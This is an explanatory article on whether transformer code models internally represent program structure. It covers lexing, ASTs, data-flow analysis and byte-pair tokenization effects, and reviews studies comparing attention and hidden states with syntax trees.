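# How transformer models represent the structure of code: syntax trees, variable origins and control flow recovered from subword tokens

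## Programs as trees and graphs, and how a transformer reads them

A language model for code reads a program as text and predicts the pieces that are missing or come next. Nearly all such models are transformers, a neural-network design that *Attention Is All You Need* introduced in 2017. The text only indirectly shows the program's structure, such as which statements sit inside others, which run only when a condition holds, and which assignment gives a variable its value. A compiler, which turns source code into something a machine can run, works out this structure using fixed rules. A transformer is trained without those rules, on text that a tokenizer has cut into fragments based on how often they occur, without regard for grammar, yet it writes programs that parse and run. Researchers have examined the internals of these models to find out whether training leads them to represent the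 program's structure, and if so, in what form.

Following that work takes a few ideas from compilers and a few from machine learning. A six-line Python function is enough to show nearly all of them:

```python
def sum_positive(xs):        # line 1
    total = 0                # line 2
    for x in xs:             # line 3
        if x > 0:            # line 4
            total += x       # line 5
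    return total             # line 6
```

The function adds up the positive numbers in a list. It returns 7 for `[3, -1, 4]` and 0 for `[-1, -2]` or an empty list.

### From text to tree

Debian's *compiler.md*, a copy of the design notes for the standard Python implementation, describes how Python splits source code into tokens, parses them into a tree, turns the tree into a sequence of instructions, arranges those into a control-flow graph, and emits the bytecode that runs.

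The cutting step is called lexing, and its products are grammar tokens: keywords, identifiers, operators and literals, plus a few markers for layout. Leaving out the comments, which the lexer ignores, the function becomes this:

```
def  sum_positive  (  xs  )  :  NEWLINE
INDENT  total  =  0  NEWLINE
for  x  in  xs  :  NEWLINE
INDENT  if  x  >  0  :  NEWLINE
INDENT  total  +=  x  NEWLINE
DEDENT  DEDENT  return  total  NEWLINE
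DEDENT  ENDMARKER
```

That makes 37 tokens, 24 of which stand for visible characters. The INDENT and DEDENT tokens come from the spaces at the start of each line. According to the Python documentation's *Lexical analysis* chapter, the lexer keeps a stack of indentation widths that starts with a single 0. Lines 2, 4 and 5 are each indented further than the line before, so the lexer pushes 4, then 8, then 12, and emits an INDENT each time. Line 6 returns to four spaces, so the lexer pops 12 and 8 and emits two DEDENTs, which close the `if` and the loop.

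Spaces elsewhere on a line only separate tokens, so `x>0` and `x > 0` give the same three tokens. Li, Deng and Nie (2025), in *TOKDRIFT*, contrast this stability with the subword tokens that language models read. Subword tokens can split an identifier or join unrelated symbols, and adding a space can shift their boundaries.

The parser then matches the grammar tokens against the rules of the language and builds an abstract syntax tree, or AST. Its inner nodes are constructs such as a loop or an assignment, and most of its leaves are names and constants. With the node names from the Python documentation's *ast* page, and a few empty fields left out, the tree looks like this:

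```
FunctionDef sum_positive (xs)
├─ Assign
│  ├─ Name total (Store)
│  └─ Constant 0
├─ For
│  ├─ Name x (Store)
│  ├─ Name xs (Load)
│  └─ If
│     ├─ Compare >
│     │  ├─ Name x (Load)
│     │  └─ Constant 0
│     └─ AugAssign +
│        ├─ Name total (Store)
│        └─ Name x (Load)
└─ Return
   └─ Name total (Load)
```

The tree has no nodes for the parentheses, colons or indentation, because its nesting carries the same information. Load means the program reads the variable at that point, and Store means the program writes to it. The tree labels `total` in `total += x` as Store only, even though the statement reads the old total before it writes the new one.

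The distance between two leaves is the number of edges on the path between them. The path from the `total` on line 6 to the one on line 2 has four edges: up to Return, up to FunctionDef, down to Assign and down to `total`. The `total` on line 5 is six edges away from the one on line 6. These distances describe how the code is nested but don't show which of the two assignments produced the number the function returns.

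### From tree to graphs

To answer that, one needs to know what can run after what. A control-flow graph records it. Its nodes are basic blocks, which are runs of instructions that always execute from start to finish, and its edges are the possible jumps from one block to another. For `sum_positive` there are five blocks and six edges:

```
A   total = 0                          then B
B   is there another element in xs?    yes: C    no: E
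C   store it in x; is x > 0?           yes: D    no: B
D   total += x                         then B
E   return total
```

Data flow builds on this graph. Lecture slides from Harvey Mudd College put the question plainly: for each use of a variable, which assignments could have set the value? Slides from Georgia Tech supply the exact condition. An assignment reaches a later point if some path through the control-flow graph leads from the one to the other without passing a further assignment to the same variable. Each such pair of assignment and use is a data-flow edge, and `sum_positive` has seven of them:

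| Where the program reads a value | Where the value may come from |
|---|---|
| `xs`, line 3 | the parameter on line 1 |
| `x`, line 4 | the loop on line 3 |
| `x`, line 5 | the loop on line 3 |
| `total`, line 5 | line 2, or line 5 on an earlier pass |
| `total`, line 6 | line 2, or line 5 |

The last row matters most. The returned `total` has two possible sources. If the list is empty or holds no positive number, block D never runs and `total` keeps the 0 from line 2. If the list holds at least one positive number, the value comes from line 5. A variable's provenance is the set of assignments its value may have come from. Here it depends on the loop and the branch, so nobody can determine it from the last line or the variable's name alone. If the single line `total = len(xs)` replaced lines 3 to 5, line 2 would no longer be a source, because every path would run through the new assignment.

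A compiler finds these sets without running the program. For every block it keeps the set of assignments that may still hold when the block ends. The set coming into a block is the union of the sets leaving the blocks before it, and an assignment inside the block strikes out all others to the same variable and adds itself:

IN(block) = union of OUT(p) over all predecessors p

OUT(block) = GEN(block) ∪ (IN(block) − KILL(block))

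GEN is what the block adds and KILL is what it removes. The two assignments to `total` are d2 and d5, named after their line numbers. On the first pass, block A sends {d2} to B, which sends it to C and E. Block D also receives {d2} and replaces it with {d5}. But D loops back to B, so one pass from top to bottom is not enough. On the second pass, B receives {d2, d5} and sends both to E. Another pass changes nothing, so the procedure stops.

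The analysis errs on the side of including too many edges. According to Georgia Tech's slides, a path may exist in the graph even if no input makes the program take it. If line 4 read `if x > 0 and x < 0`, line 5 could never run, but the graph would still list it as a source.

Studies of code models define their edges slightly differently. Allamanis, Brockschmidt and Khademi (2017), in *Learning to Represent Programs with Graphs*, link each variable to every place where the program may last have written it, and use a separate kind of edge to link an assigned variable to the variables on the right-hand side. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *GraphCodeBERT*, combine both in one relation, called "where-the-value-comes-from". In their example function, `x` occurs four times, and the last `x`, which is returned, can take its value from the second or third occurrence but never from the first.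 This case is harder than `sum_positive`, where every earlier `total` is a source of the last one. A model that only matched names would draw the right edges for line 6 of `sum_positive`, but would wrongly link the first and last `x` in Guo and colleagues' function.

### Inside a transformer

A transformer takes a sequence of subword tokens and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. Attention by itself ignores the order of the tokens (Chirkova and Troshin, 2021, *Empirical Study of Transformers for Source Code*), so the model needs another source of order information. Older designs add a second vector that encodes each token's position, while others build relative position into the attention step.

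The vectors then go up through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. An attention part moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, a small network, works on each position alone. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its result to it:

h ← h + attention(h)

h ← h + feedforward(h)

Real models also rescale the vectors at each step. Interpretability researchers call the running vector at each position the residual stream, and its value at a given layer and position a hidden state. Because each layer only adds to this vector, a late layer can still use what an early one added, unless something in between has cancelled it.

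Only attention moves information between positions, so the model can link the `total` on line 6 to the `total` on line 5 only through attention. The information can move directly, or it can move first to a token in between, such as a line break, and then to its destination in a later layer.

The attention part consists of many attention heads working side by side. Each head multiplies every hidden state by three learned matrices and gets a query, a key and a value for each position. Loosely, the query describes what a position is looking for, the key what a position offers, and the value what it hands over. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the standard formula:

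Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The rows of Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the number of entries in each query. The product QKᵀ contains one score for every pair of positions. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with d, and the softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1.

Suppose, for example, that d = 64, so √d = 8, and that the query at the last `total` scores 40 against the `total` on line 2, 40 against the one on line 5 and 8 against `xs`, with no other tokens in the context. Dividing by √d gives scaled scores of 5, 5 and 1. The softmax raises e to each of these, which gives about 148, 148 and 2.7, and divides each result by their sum. Each earlier `total` gets just under half of the weight and `xs` gets less than 1 percent, so a single head can attend to both sources of a variable at once. The head then adds up the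 value vectors in those proportions, multiplies the sum by another learned matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at line 6.

Transformers differ in which positions an attention head can use. In an encoder, every position attends to every other. CodeBERT, the subject of many early studies, is an encoder. *What Do They Capture?* (Wan, Sui and colleagues, 2022) describes the training method CodeBERT takes from BERT, an earlier model of ordinary language. The method selects 15 percent of the tokens, hides most of those, and trains the model to predict the originals from the context on both sides. In a decoder, the design of most current language models, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. A causal mask sets the score for every later position to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a weight of exactly zero. The decoder predicts the next token at each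 position, so it can generate text one token at a time.

Because of the mask, a decoder's hidden state at `total = 0` is the same whatever comes afterwards, so it cannot record that line 5 will change the variable. The model has to make that link later, at the token where the variable is used. This is harder in loops, where a value can come from further down the file. If the loop body printed `total` just before updating it, the printed value could come from the line below from the second pass on. The graphs of Allamanis and colleagues include edges to such later tokens. An encoder's head can attend along one of these edges from the use to its source, but a decoder's head at the `print` cannot, though a head at the update could look back at the `print`. Results from CodeBERT, an encoder, therefore do not automatically carry over to the models that people now use for programming.

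The simplest copying mechanism in transformers is the induction head. If the current token has occurred earlier in the text, the induction head makes the token that followed it last time more likely to come next. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that records, at each position, which token came just before. The induction head's query at the current token matches positions where that token is recorded as the preceding one, and the head copies the token at those positions towards the output.

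If a second function follows `sum_positive` in the same file, and each word is one token, an induction head at the new `return` finds the old one and raises the probability of `total`, whether or not the new function has a variable of that name. Within `sum_positive`, the same mechanism can favor syntax errors. Earlier in the function, `total` is followed by `=` and `+=`, so the head raises the probability of those tokens after `return total`, where neither is valid, and other parts of the model have to counteract it. This copying requires no tree or data flow, but it produces many correct predictions because code is so repetitive. Researchers therefore have to rule it out to show that a model traces variables.

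### Three strengths of claim

Researchers who report that a transformer has learned the structure of code may be making any of three different claims.

The weakest claim is that structure correlates with attention, meaning that heads put more weight on pairs of tokens that the tree or the data-flow graph connects than on other pairs. Wan and colleagues test a version of this by counting how many strongly attended pairs share a parent in the syntax tree, as `x` and `0` on line 4 share the Compare node. But related tokens also tend to be close together, so a head that simply puts more weight on nearby positions will score well even if the model doesn't represent the tree. Wan and colleagues exclude adjacent tokens, which removes the easiest cases, but related tokens still tend to be closer together in the remaining pairs.

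Claiming that structure can be decoded from the hidden states requires more evidence. A researcher trains a probe, a small separate model, to predict some property of the program from the vectors, for example that the last `total` is four edges from the one on line 2 and six from the one on line 5. If the probe succeeds on programs it wasn't trained on, the vectors carry information about the tree. The transformer may not use that information, because hidden states contain much that later layers don't use. A powerful enough probe can also compute part of the answer from the tokens alone.

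The strongest claim is that the model causally uses the structure to produce its output, and testing it requires intervening in the model while it runs. For example, a good decoder given `sum_positive` followed by `assert sum_positive([3, -1, 4]) ==` continues with 7. The test is to block only the attention that carries information from line 5 to later positions. If the model relies on that data-flow edge, its answer should move towards 0, the value that line 2 alone would give. If the answer stays at 7, the model reached it another way, perhaps from the function's name. A nonsensical answer would suggest that blocking the attention damaged something more general than one edge.

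A model can meet the strongest standard, causal use of the tree, and still fail the weakest, attention weights that resemble the tree. For example, it might pass information along the tree in several short hops, so that no single head's weights resemble it. How closely attention weights match the tree is therefore poor evidence of whether the model uses the tree causally.

The statement that a model contains something "functionally similar to a syntax tree" is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean that some heads attend along the tree's edges, that a probe can reconstruct the tree from hidden states, or that the model's predictions depend on an internal tree. Only the last matches a syntax tree's role in a compiler, where every later step works from the tree, so a wrong tree gives a wrong program.

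## How byte-pair encoding splits code, and what the splits change

Most current language models get their vocabulary of subword tokens from byte-pair encoding, or BPE. Philip Gage published the method in 1994 to compress data, and it still serves that purpose, since text encoded as fewer tokens takes less computation to process.

### Building a vocabulary by merging pairs

BPE starts from text cut into single characters. It counts every pair of neighbors, joins the most frequent pair into a new vocabulary entry wherever it occurs, and counts again. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Four lines are enough to show it, even if they don't form a working program:

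```python
def run():
def end():
def f(n):
    del n
```

Suppose a preliminary step has dropped the spaces and separated letters from symbols, so that pairs form only inside strings such as `def`, `run` and `():`. The first four merges are then:

| Merge | Most frequent pairs | New token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `d`+`e` 4, `e`+`f` 3, `)`+`:` 3, `(`+`)` 2 | `de` |
| 2 | `de`+`f` 3, `)`+`:` 3, `(`+`)` 2 | `def` |
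| 3 | `)`+`:` 3, `(`+`)` 2 | `):` |
| 4 | `(`+`):` 2 | `():` |

All other pairs occur once, and the tie at the second merge goes to the pair that comes first in the text. To encode new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order. Both `def` and `del` are keywords, but the tokenizer keeps `def` whole and leaves `del` as `de` and `l` because `del` was rare in the corpus. It splits the new identifier `undef` into `u`, `n` and `def`. A closing parenthesis can end up in `)`, `):` or `():`, depending on its neighbors, while a compiler's lexer would always make it a separate token.

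*From Where Words Come* (Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov, 2026) uses byte-level byte-pair encoding, which starts from bytes instead of characters, so it can encode any text. After tens of thousands of merges, a frequent string such as `return` is usually one token, and the model gets a single vector for it, with no access to the letters. Only rare strings are split into short pieces or single bytes. StarCoder2's vocabulary has about 49,000 entries, Qwen2.5-Coder's 151,000 and CodeGemma's 262,000.

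### Where a real tokenizer cuts

The preliminary step in the toy example also exists in practice. It is called pre-tokenization: a fixed pattern cuts the text into pieces, and no merge may cross from one piece into the next. The patterns differ between model families. Llama 3's lets a run of letters take along one space or symbol in front of it, and keeps a run of symbols together with any line break after it. Applied to `sum_positive`, with `·` for a space and `↵` for a line break, it gives 33 pieces:

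```
def | ·sum | _positive | (xs | ):↵
··· | ·total | ·= | · | 0 | ↵
··· | ·for | ·x | ·in | ·xs | :↵
······· | ·if | ·x | ·> | · | 0 | :↵
··········· | ·total | ·+= | ·x | ↵
··· | ·return | ·total | ↵
```

The merges then happen only within these pieces, so every token is a piece or part of one. The lexer produced a similar number of tokens, 37, but with different boundaries. The function's name is one identifier for the lexer but at least two BPE tokens. The piece `):↵` contains three grammar tokens. An INDENT corresponds to three spaces plus the space attached to the next word, and a DEDENT corresponds to no characters.

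These splits affect how easily a model can trace a variable. All three occurrences of `total` follow a space, so they are tokenized identically. But the parameter `xs` is part of `(xs` on line 1 and `·xs` on line 3. If `·xs` is a single token, the two occurrences share no token. An induction head, which matches repeated tokens, cannot connect them until an earlier layer has encoded that both contain the same name.

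Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, measured how common such mismatches are in 200 snippets from each of six programming languages. They counted how often a punctuation character shared a token with the character after it. With the tokenizers of Qwen 3, Llama 3 and OLMo 2, this happened for 68 percent of punctuation characters in Python and 65 percent in Java. With Gemma's it was 25 percent in both, so the rate depends heavily on the tokenizer.

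Identifiers cause the opposite problem, because BPE splits them into pieces. In *On the Effect of Token Merging on Pre-trained Models for Code*, Saad, Sharma and colleagues (2025) found that BPE sequences for C and C++ functions were about twice as long as the grammar-token sequences. The BPE sequence for `sum_positive` is unusually short because the function's names are short and made of common words.

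### Tokens that training barely reaches

A large repository can repeat one long name so often that BPE gives it a vocabulary entry, even though hardly any other code contains it. If the name then rarely or never appears in the model's training text, its vector stays close to its random starting value, and the entry is called an under-trained token. Chizhov and colleagues point to one in StarCoder2 that appears to be a method or variable name containing placeholder Latin text with a typo. The vocabulary also holds the shorter strings that BPE created while building that name, and many of those are under-trained too.

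Researchers examined the 2 percent of tokens in each of three code models whose vectors most resembled those of known unused tokens. In StarCoder2, 44 percent of these were whole or partial variable and function names. In Qwen2.5-Coder, which has a vocabulary three times as large, 93 percent were words or characters outside the Latin alphabet and almost none were names.

Their remedy, source-attributed BPE, changes the rule for choosing the next merge. In the best-performing version, a pair's score is

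score = F · log R · L

where F is the pair's frequency, R the number of repositories that contain it and L the number of programming languages. A pair that occurs 10,000 times in a single repository scores zero, because log 1 = 0. A pair that occurs 500 times across 100 repositories and five languages scores about 11,500 with natural logarithms. Encoding new text works exactly as before.

Chizhov and colleagues trained 100-million-parameter models on the old and new vocabularies. They prompted each model to repeat 646 suspicious tokens and counted a token as under-trained if the model gave it a probability below 1 percent. The count fell from 640 with ordinary BPE to 44 with the new vocabulary, and compression improved slightly. Most of those 44 are fragments such as `OOLEAN`, which BPE needs to build `BOOLEAN`. The models were too small for serious programming tests, so it is still unknown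 whether a cleaner vocabulary leads to better code.

### One program, two tokenizations

Li and colleagues built TokDrift to measure how a model's answers change when a rewrite moves the subword boundaries but preserves the program's behavior. In their opening example, a tokenizer splits `.factorial` into `.factor` and `ial`. Adding a space after the dot changes the tokens to `.` and `·factorial`. The model translated the program correctly with the space, but without it, the translation defined the factorial function as `comb` but later called it `combin`.

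The full experiment covers nine models: a small, medium and large one from each of the Llama 3, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder families. Eight benchmarks supply 1,546 Java and Python inputs for bug fixing, translation and summarization. In the summarization tasks, the model rewrites the program from its own description so that automated tests can check the result. The models always pick their most probable next token, so random sampling cannot cause a difference.

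Li and colleagues apply 24 rewrite rules, one at a time. Six change the casing of identifiers, for example from `closestPair` to `closest_pair`. They keep the words in a name, unlike the renaming tests of program understanding that remove its meaning. The other 18 insert a space beside an operator or punctuation mark. The main measure is called sensitivity:

sensitivity = inputs whose correctness flips / inputs that the rule changes

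Suppose a rule changes 200 programs, and the model's output goes from right to wrong on eight and from wrong to right on six. Accuracy falls by one percentage point, but sensitivity is 14/200, or 7 percent.

Average sensitivity was 9.26 percent for the naming rules and 8.29 percent for the spacing rules. Across all rules, it was 6.09 percent for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the most accurate model. Li and colleagues also mention a maximum of 60 percent for this model under a single rule, which they don't name. A rule's sensitivity is calculated only from the programs it changes, so this maximum may be based on few cases. Larger models were usually less sensitive to spacing, but size made no significant difference for the naming rules.

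The effect on accuracy was much smaller, because many flips cancelled out. Averaged over the nine models, the changes ranged from a loss of 2.90 percentage points to a gain of 0.32. The largest loss came from adding a space after every operator or punctuation mark in Java. This rule also caused the biggest drop for a single model, from 43.15 to 34.88 percent for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The table shows some of the narrower rules, along with how often the new spelling occurs on GitHub for every 100 occurrences of the old one:

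| Rewrite | Accuracy change, Java | Accuracy change, Python | New per 100 old, Java | New per 100 old, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `()` to `( )` | −1.09 | −0.72 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| `.name` to `. name` | −1.15 | −0.62 | 16.22 | 37.94 |
| `(name` to `( name` | −0.36 | −0.40 | 3.84 | 2.76 |
| `))` to `) )` | −0.30 | −0.16 | 3.33 | 4.07 |
| `).` to `) .` | −0.16 | not applied | 0.06 | not applied |

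### Unfamiliar tokens or unfamiliar style?

The two right-hand columns are hard to interpret because writing `( )` instead of `()` changes the tokens but also produces code that few people write. A model might do worse on such code even if it read one character at a time.

Rarity alone doesn't explain the pattern. The spelling `) .` is the rarest in the table but lowered accuracy the least in Java, while `. name` is fairly common and lowered it the most. This comparison is rough, because the rules affect different numbers of programs and opposite flips cancel out. `. name` may lower accuracy more because it often changes how the tokenizer splits an identifier, as it did with `.factorial`. Li and colleagues found a higher flip rate in programs where such changes occurred. Under the naming rules, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B flipped on 10.57 percent of the programs in which at least one identifier split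 differently, and on 6.58 percent of the others. Under the spacing rules, the figures were 7.37 and 5.09 percent. Part of the gap may come from length, since a program with many identifiers is more likely to contain one that splits differently.

Changing only the splits, while keeping the text the same, separates the two causes. A vocabulary that contains `total` also contains shorter pieces that spell it, although the tokenizer would never split the word that way. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three instruction-tuned models with such alternative splits on 20 benchmarks, most of them in ordinary English. Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4 percent of its usual performance with random splits and 90.8 percent with single characters. Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7 and 79.4 percent, and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1 and 62.0 percent.

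Zheng and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B did better on one code task when they split the text into single characters instead of the model's normal tokens. The task was to choose the right description of a code snippet from four options, and accuracy rose from 68.6 percent to 82.9 percent. They suggest that single characters gave the model more direct access to the spelling.

In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) used the same technique on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. OLMo-2-7B solved some of the problems only when the prompt was split in an unusual way. Changing the split can therefore help as well as hurt, as it did in TokDrift.

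These experiments suggest that token splits absent from the training data only slightly reduce a strong instruction-tuned model's performance on their own. TokDrift's flips probably come from a mix of new token boundaries, unusual style, and programs the model could barely solve, where any small edit may change the result. TokDrift's design does not allow the contribution of each to be measured.

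### How early layers put words back together

If a model can read the same word in several splits, it has to represent the versions similarly at some point. Li and colleagues looked for this in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B by measuring the cosine similarity between hidden states before and after a rewrite, at the last token of each changed fragment. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The similarity was close to 0 at the input, rose in the middle layers and fell again at the end. For the fragments `( )` and `) .`, it stayed low even in the middle layers.

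Li and colleagues conclude that the trouble originates in the early layers. But different tokens have different embeddings, so low similarity at the input is expected and doesn't show that the fault is there. The rise in similarity afterwards is more informative because it shows that later layers treat most of the rewritten fragments much like the originals. They did not intervene in the hidden states, so their results don't establish whether the remaining differences cause the wrong answers.

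Jain and colleagues made a similar comparison over the course of training, keeping the text fixed. On HumanEval prompts, the differences between splits shrank but did not disappear in the early and middle layers as OLMo-2-7B trained. They grew only at the last point measured in the network, which differs from the previous point only by a rescaling step, so the growth may partly reflect a change of scale.

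In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama2-7B combines the pieces of English words that it reads as several tokens. They took the hidden state at a word's last token and inserted this one vector into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the whole word 64 percent of the time, so in those cases a single position held all of it. For 22.6 percent of the words, no layer's vector worked.

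In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained probes to identify nearby tokens from a hidden state. At the last piece of a word, the probes soon could not identify the previous piece, or even the current one. The researchers interpret this as the model replacing information about the pieces with a representation of the whole. They then searched for other groups of tokens with the same pattern, and in Llama-3-8b these included chunks of code. The search is a heuristic with no list of correct answers to check it against, so the result only hints that models also combine tokens this way in code.

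Neither result shows which components are responsible. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) found from GPT-2's weights that its first attention layer favors tokens that are both close together and related, as the pieces of a word are. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) swapped activations between runs of Llama2-7B, a technique called activation patching.

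Busigin and Pinter split words that are normally single tokens, so that they could use the intact word's vector as a target. For example, they split `poor` into `po`+`or` and `error` into `err`+`or`. Both words end in the same piece, so the model can distinguish them at that position only through attention. They then took the attention output at `or` from the run on `poor` and inserted it into the run on `error`. In the model's second layer, swaps like this moved the result an average of 53 percent of the way towards the first word's target, across thousands of pairs. The equivalent swap between ordinary two-word phrases moved it only 6.2 percent.

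They also used pairs that share the first piece, such as `fo`+`lder` and `fo`+`od`. For these pairs, swapping the attention output closed only 1 percent of the gap, while swapping the feed-forward output closed 53 percent. Attention thus carries the identity of the earlier piece to the current one, and the feed-forward part combines the two. In words of up to six pieces, the pieces in between pass the information along. Attention and the feed-forward part had the same roles in all twelve models they tested. Models with rotary position encoding, a common relative scheme, needed one to five layers for most of this processing, and those with learned absolute positions needed five to ten.

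It is unclear how far this carries over to code. The patching experiments used only English words common enough to have their own token. If a name like `sortedLst` is new to the model, the model may have no stored word to retrieve and would have to build a representation from the pieces. The experiments also did not study fused tokens such as `):↵`, where the model has to extract several grammar tokens from one vector.

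Reassembly also affects where researchers should look for variables. Because of a decoder's causal mask, the complete name `sum_positive` is not available before its last piece.

### Prompts that end inside a token

Models handle unusual splits better when reading them than when continuing from them. A programmer might type `def main()`, a natural place to stop, and ask for a completion. But many tokenizers have a single token for `():`, so the prompt ends in the middle of that token. In the training data, `():` always appeared as that one token, so a prompt that ends in a separate `()` is evidence that no colon follows.

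A prompt can end in the middle of a token, which Xu and colleagues call the partial token problem. They tested its effect by giving models a complete Python snippet and the beginning of a copy to continue. Qwen3-32B continued correctly in 88.48 percent of cases when the copy stopped at a token boundary, but in 5.05 percent when it stopped after a punctuation mark inside a token. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 99.23 to 5.20 percent. Larger models did no better, perhaps because they have learned more thoroughly how their tokenizer usually splits text.

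A model can fail to complete a line of code when the prompt ends inside a token, yet complete the same line from a slightly shorter prompt that ends at a token boundary. With Llama 3's tokenizer, if `):↵` is a single token, the prompt `def sum_positive(xs)` ends inside it, while `def sum_positive(xs` ends just before it. These failures don't show that the model lacks the grammar, so completion tests of syntax have to account for where the prompt ends.

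Software can also correct the problem when the model runs. Token healing removes the last token of the prompt, and the model then generates a replacement that starts with the removed text. This raised Qwen3-32B to 94.09 percent. ByteSampler evaluates every valid token sequence that could cover the prompt. It reached 100 percent with about one extra run of the model per prompt.

### Averaging the pieces

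To compare a model with a syntax tree, researchers need one vector for each grammar token, but the model provides one for each subword. Most structural studies take the average. Saad and colleagues give the formula, here in slightly different notation:

v(t) = (1 / |S|) · Σ h(j), summed over all j in S

S is the set of subword positions that belong to grammar token t, and h(j) is the hidden state at position j. The vector for `sum_positive` would be the mean of the hidden states at `·sum` and `_positive`.

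Saad and colleagues fine-tuned six code models with this averaging done inside the model, so that the remaining layers processed the shorter sequence. On two classification tasks, averaging before the fourth layer usually lowered the scores. CodeBERT's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for detecting vulnerable code fell from 93.86 to 91.69 when the averaging came directly after the embeddings. Averaging in layers 10 to 12 often did no harm, which fits the idea that early layers need the separate pieces to build a representation of the whole. Translation between programming languages was less sensitive, and early averaging sometimes improved it.

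By convention, researchers average the vectors of an identifier's subword pieces. Their lexer decides which pieces belong together, so a probe that recovers a tree from the averages doesn't show that the model found the identifier boundaries itself. In a decoder, the average also mixes the last piece's vector, which is computed from the whole name, with vectors computed before the name was complete.

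Averaging token vectors also can't separate symbols that the tokenizer has merged into one token. Syntax trees leave out most punctuation, so a token like `):↵` causes little trouble, but `(xs` joins a parenthesis to a name that the tree needs. If the tokenizer keeps `(xs` as one token, the parenthesis and the name share a single vector.

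## Attention weights compared with the syntax tree

Attention weights are the easiest part of a transformer to compare with a syntax tree, because both relate pairs of tokens. A head gives each pair a weight, and the tree shows whether the two tokens are under the same node. A researcher only has to run the model on existing programs and count how often strong weights connect tokens under the same node, without training a probe or changing the model.

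Most of these counts come from studies published between 2022 and 2024, many of them on CodeBERT and other encoders of its generation. Current coding models are mostly much larger decoders, so the figures are now of historical interest. The method's weaknesses still matter, because newer studies of attention share several of them.

### Counting links that follow the tree

Wan and colleagues studied CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, which has the same architecture but also receives data-flow edges during training. Each model has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. The researchers ran the models on 5,000 code snippets and treated every weight above 0.3 as a strong link. For each head, they calculated the share of strong links that join related tokens:

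p(f) = Σ 1[α(i,j) > θ] · f(i,j) / Σ 1[α(i,j) > θ]

Here α(i,j) is the attention weight from token i to token j, and θ is the threshold of 0.3. The bracket 1[…] equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The function f(i,j) equals 1 if the two tokens have the same parent in the tree and are not adjacent in the text. Both sums run over all pairs of tokens in all programs.

The trees in this study keep keywords as leaves, so `for` and `in` share a parent, although Python's own `ast` module drops both words. Suppose a head has five strong links in `sum_positive`:

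| Strong link | Relation in the tree | f |
|---|---|---|
| `for` to `in`, line 3 | both under the loop | 1 |
| `total` to `0`, line 2 | both under the assignment | 1 |
| `x` to `0`, line 4 | both under the comparison | 1 |
| `x` to `>`, line 4 | same parent, but adjacent | 0 |
| `total`, line 6, to `total`, line 5 | different parents | 0 |

The head's share is 3/5, or 60 percent. The last link lowers the share even though it follows a data-flow edge, so a head that specialized in tracing variables would score badly.

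The highest share was 67.25 percent in CodeBERT (layer 11, head 1) and 59 percent in GraphCodeBERT (layer 12, head 9). Wan and colleagues concluded that attention aligns strongly with the syntax tree, especially in the deeper layers. Both figures come from the best of up to 144 heads, so they describe a specialized head rather than a typical one.

To identify heads that merely attend to fixed positions, the researchers measured how much each head's weights vary between programs:

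variability = Σ |α(i,j) − ᾱ(i,j)| / (2 · Σ α(i,j))

The term ᾱ(i,j) is the average weight between positions i and j over all programs, and the sums cover the first ten tokens of each program. A head that always attends to the next token has the same weights in every program, so it scores 0. A head that puts its weight on different positions in every program scores close to 1. CodeBERT's best-aligned head depended on content, while a head in layer 2 mostly attended to the next token.

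High variability rules out a purely positional head but doesn't show that the head follows the tree. A head that attends to the last token with the same name varies just as much. The measure also covers only the first ten tokens, which in a Python function are mostly the header. In `sum_positive` they end at `for`, so the measure includes only the first word of the loop and none of the branch.

### What a head could score without the tree

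Wan and colleagues give no figure for chance, but it can be roughly estimated from the running example. If punctuation also counts as leaves, the 24 visible tokens of `sum_positive` form 276 pairs. Of these, 27 share a parent, and 13 of those are not adjacent. A head with randomly placed links would therefore score about 5 percent, far below the best heads. In longer programs the chance figure would usually be lower, because the total number of pairs grows much faster than the number of sibling pairs.

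A baseline that uses only position is harder to beat. A head that always attended to the token two places ahead would be attending to a sibling in 7 of 22 cases (32 percent), without representing any grammar. If adjacent pairs counted, a head that always attended to the next token would reach 61 percent, close to the published maximum. Whether a study excludes adjacent tokens can therefore affect its result more than which model it examines.

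*Benchmarking Language Models for Code Syntax Understanding* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2022) explicitly compares attention with a baseline based on position. Its dataset, CodeSyntax, contains 18,701 Python functions and 13,711 Java functions, none of which the tested code models had seen in training. It labels more than two million links by type, such as the link from a condition to its body. For the token at one end of a link, a head is correct if its largest attention weight falls on the first token at the other end. For each type of link, the model gets the score of its best head.

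The simplest baseline always picks the token at a fixed distance, using the best distance for each type of link. Another always picks the next occurrence of a fixed keyword, and a combined baseline uses whichever of the two works better. These are the average scores in percent:

| | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed distance | 43.6 | 52.7 |
| Fixed distance or keyword | 49.4 | 60.4 |
| CuBERT, trained on code | 39.2 | 39.7 |
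| CodeBERT, trained on code and text | 33.1 | 36.3 |
| RoBERTa, trained on ordinary text | 34.5 | 34.7 |

No model beat the fixed distance. GraphCodeBERT reached 39.3 percent on Python. RoBERTa has the same architecture as CodeBERT but wasn't trained on a code corpus, and it still did slightly better than CodeBERT on Python. Much of what these heads pick up therefore doesn't come from learning the grammar of a programming language. In the same test on English sentences, the best model, BERT-large, did beat the fixed distance, with 64.6 percent against 47.1 percent.

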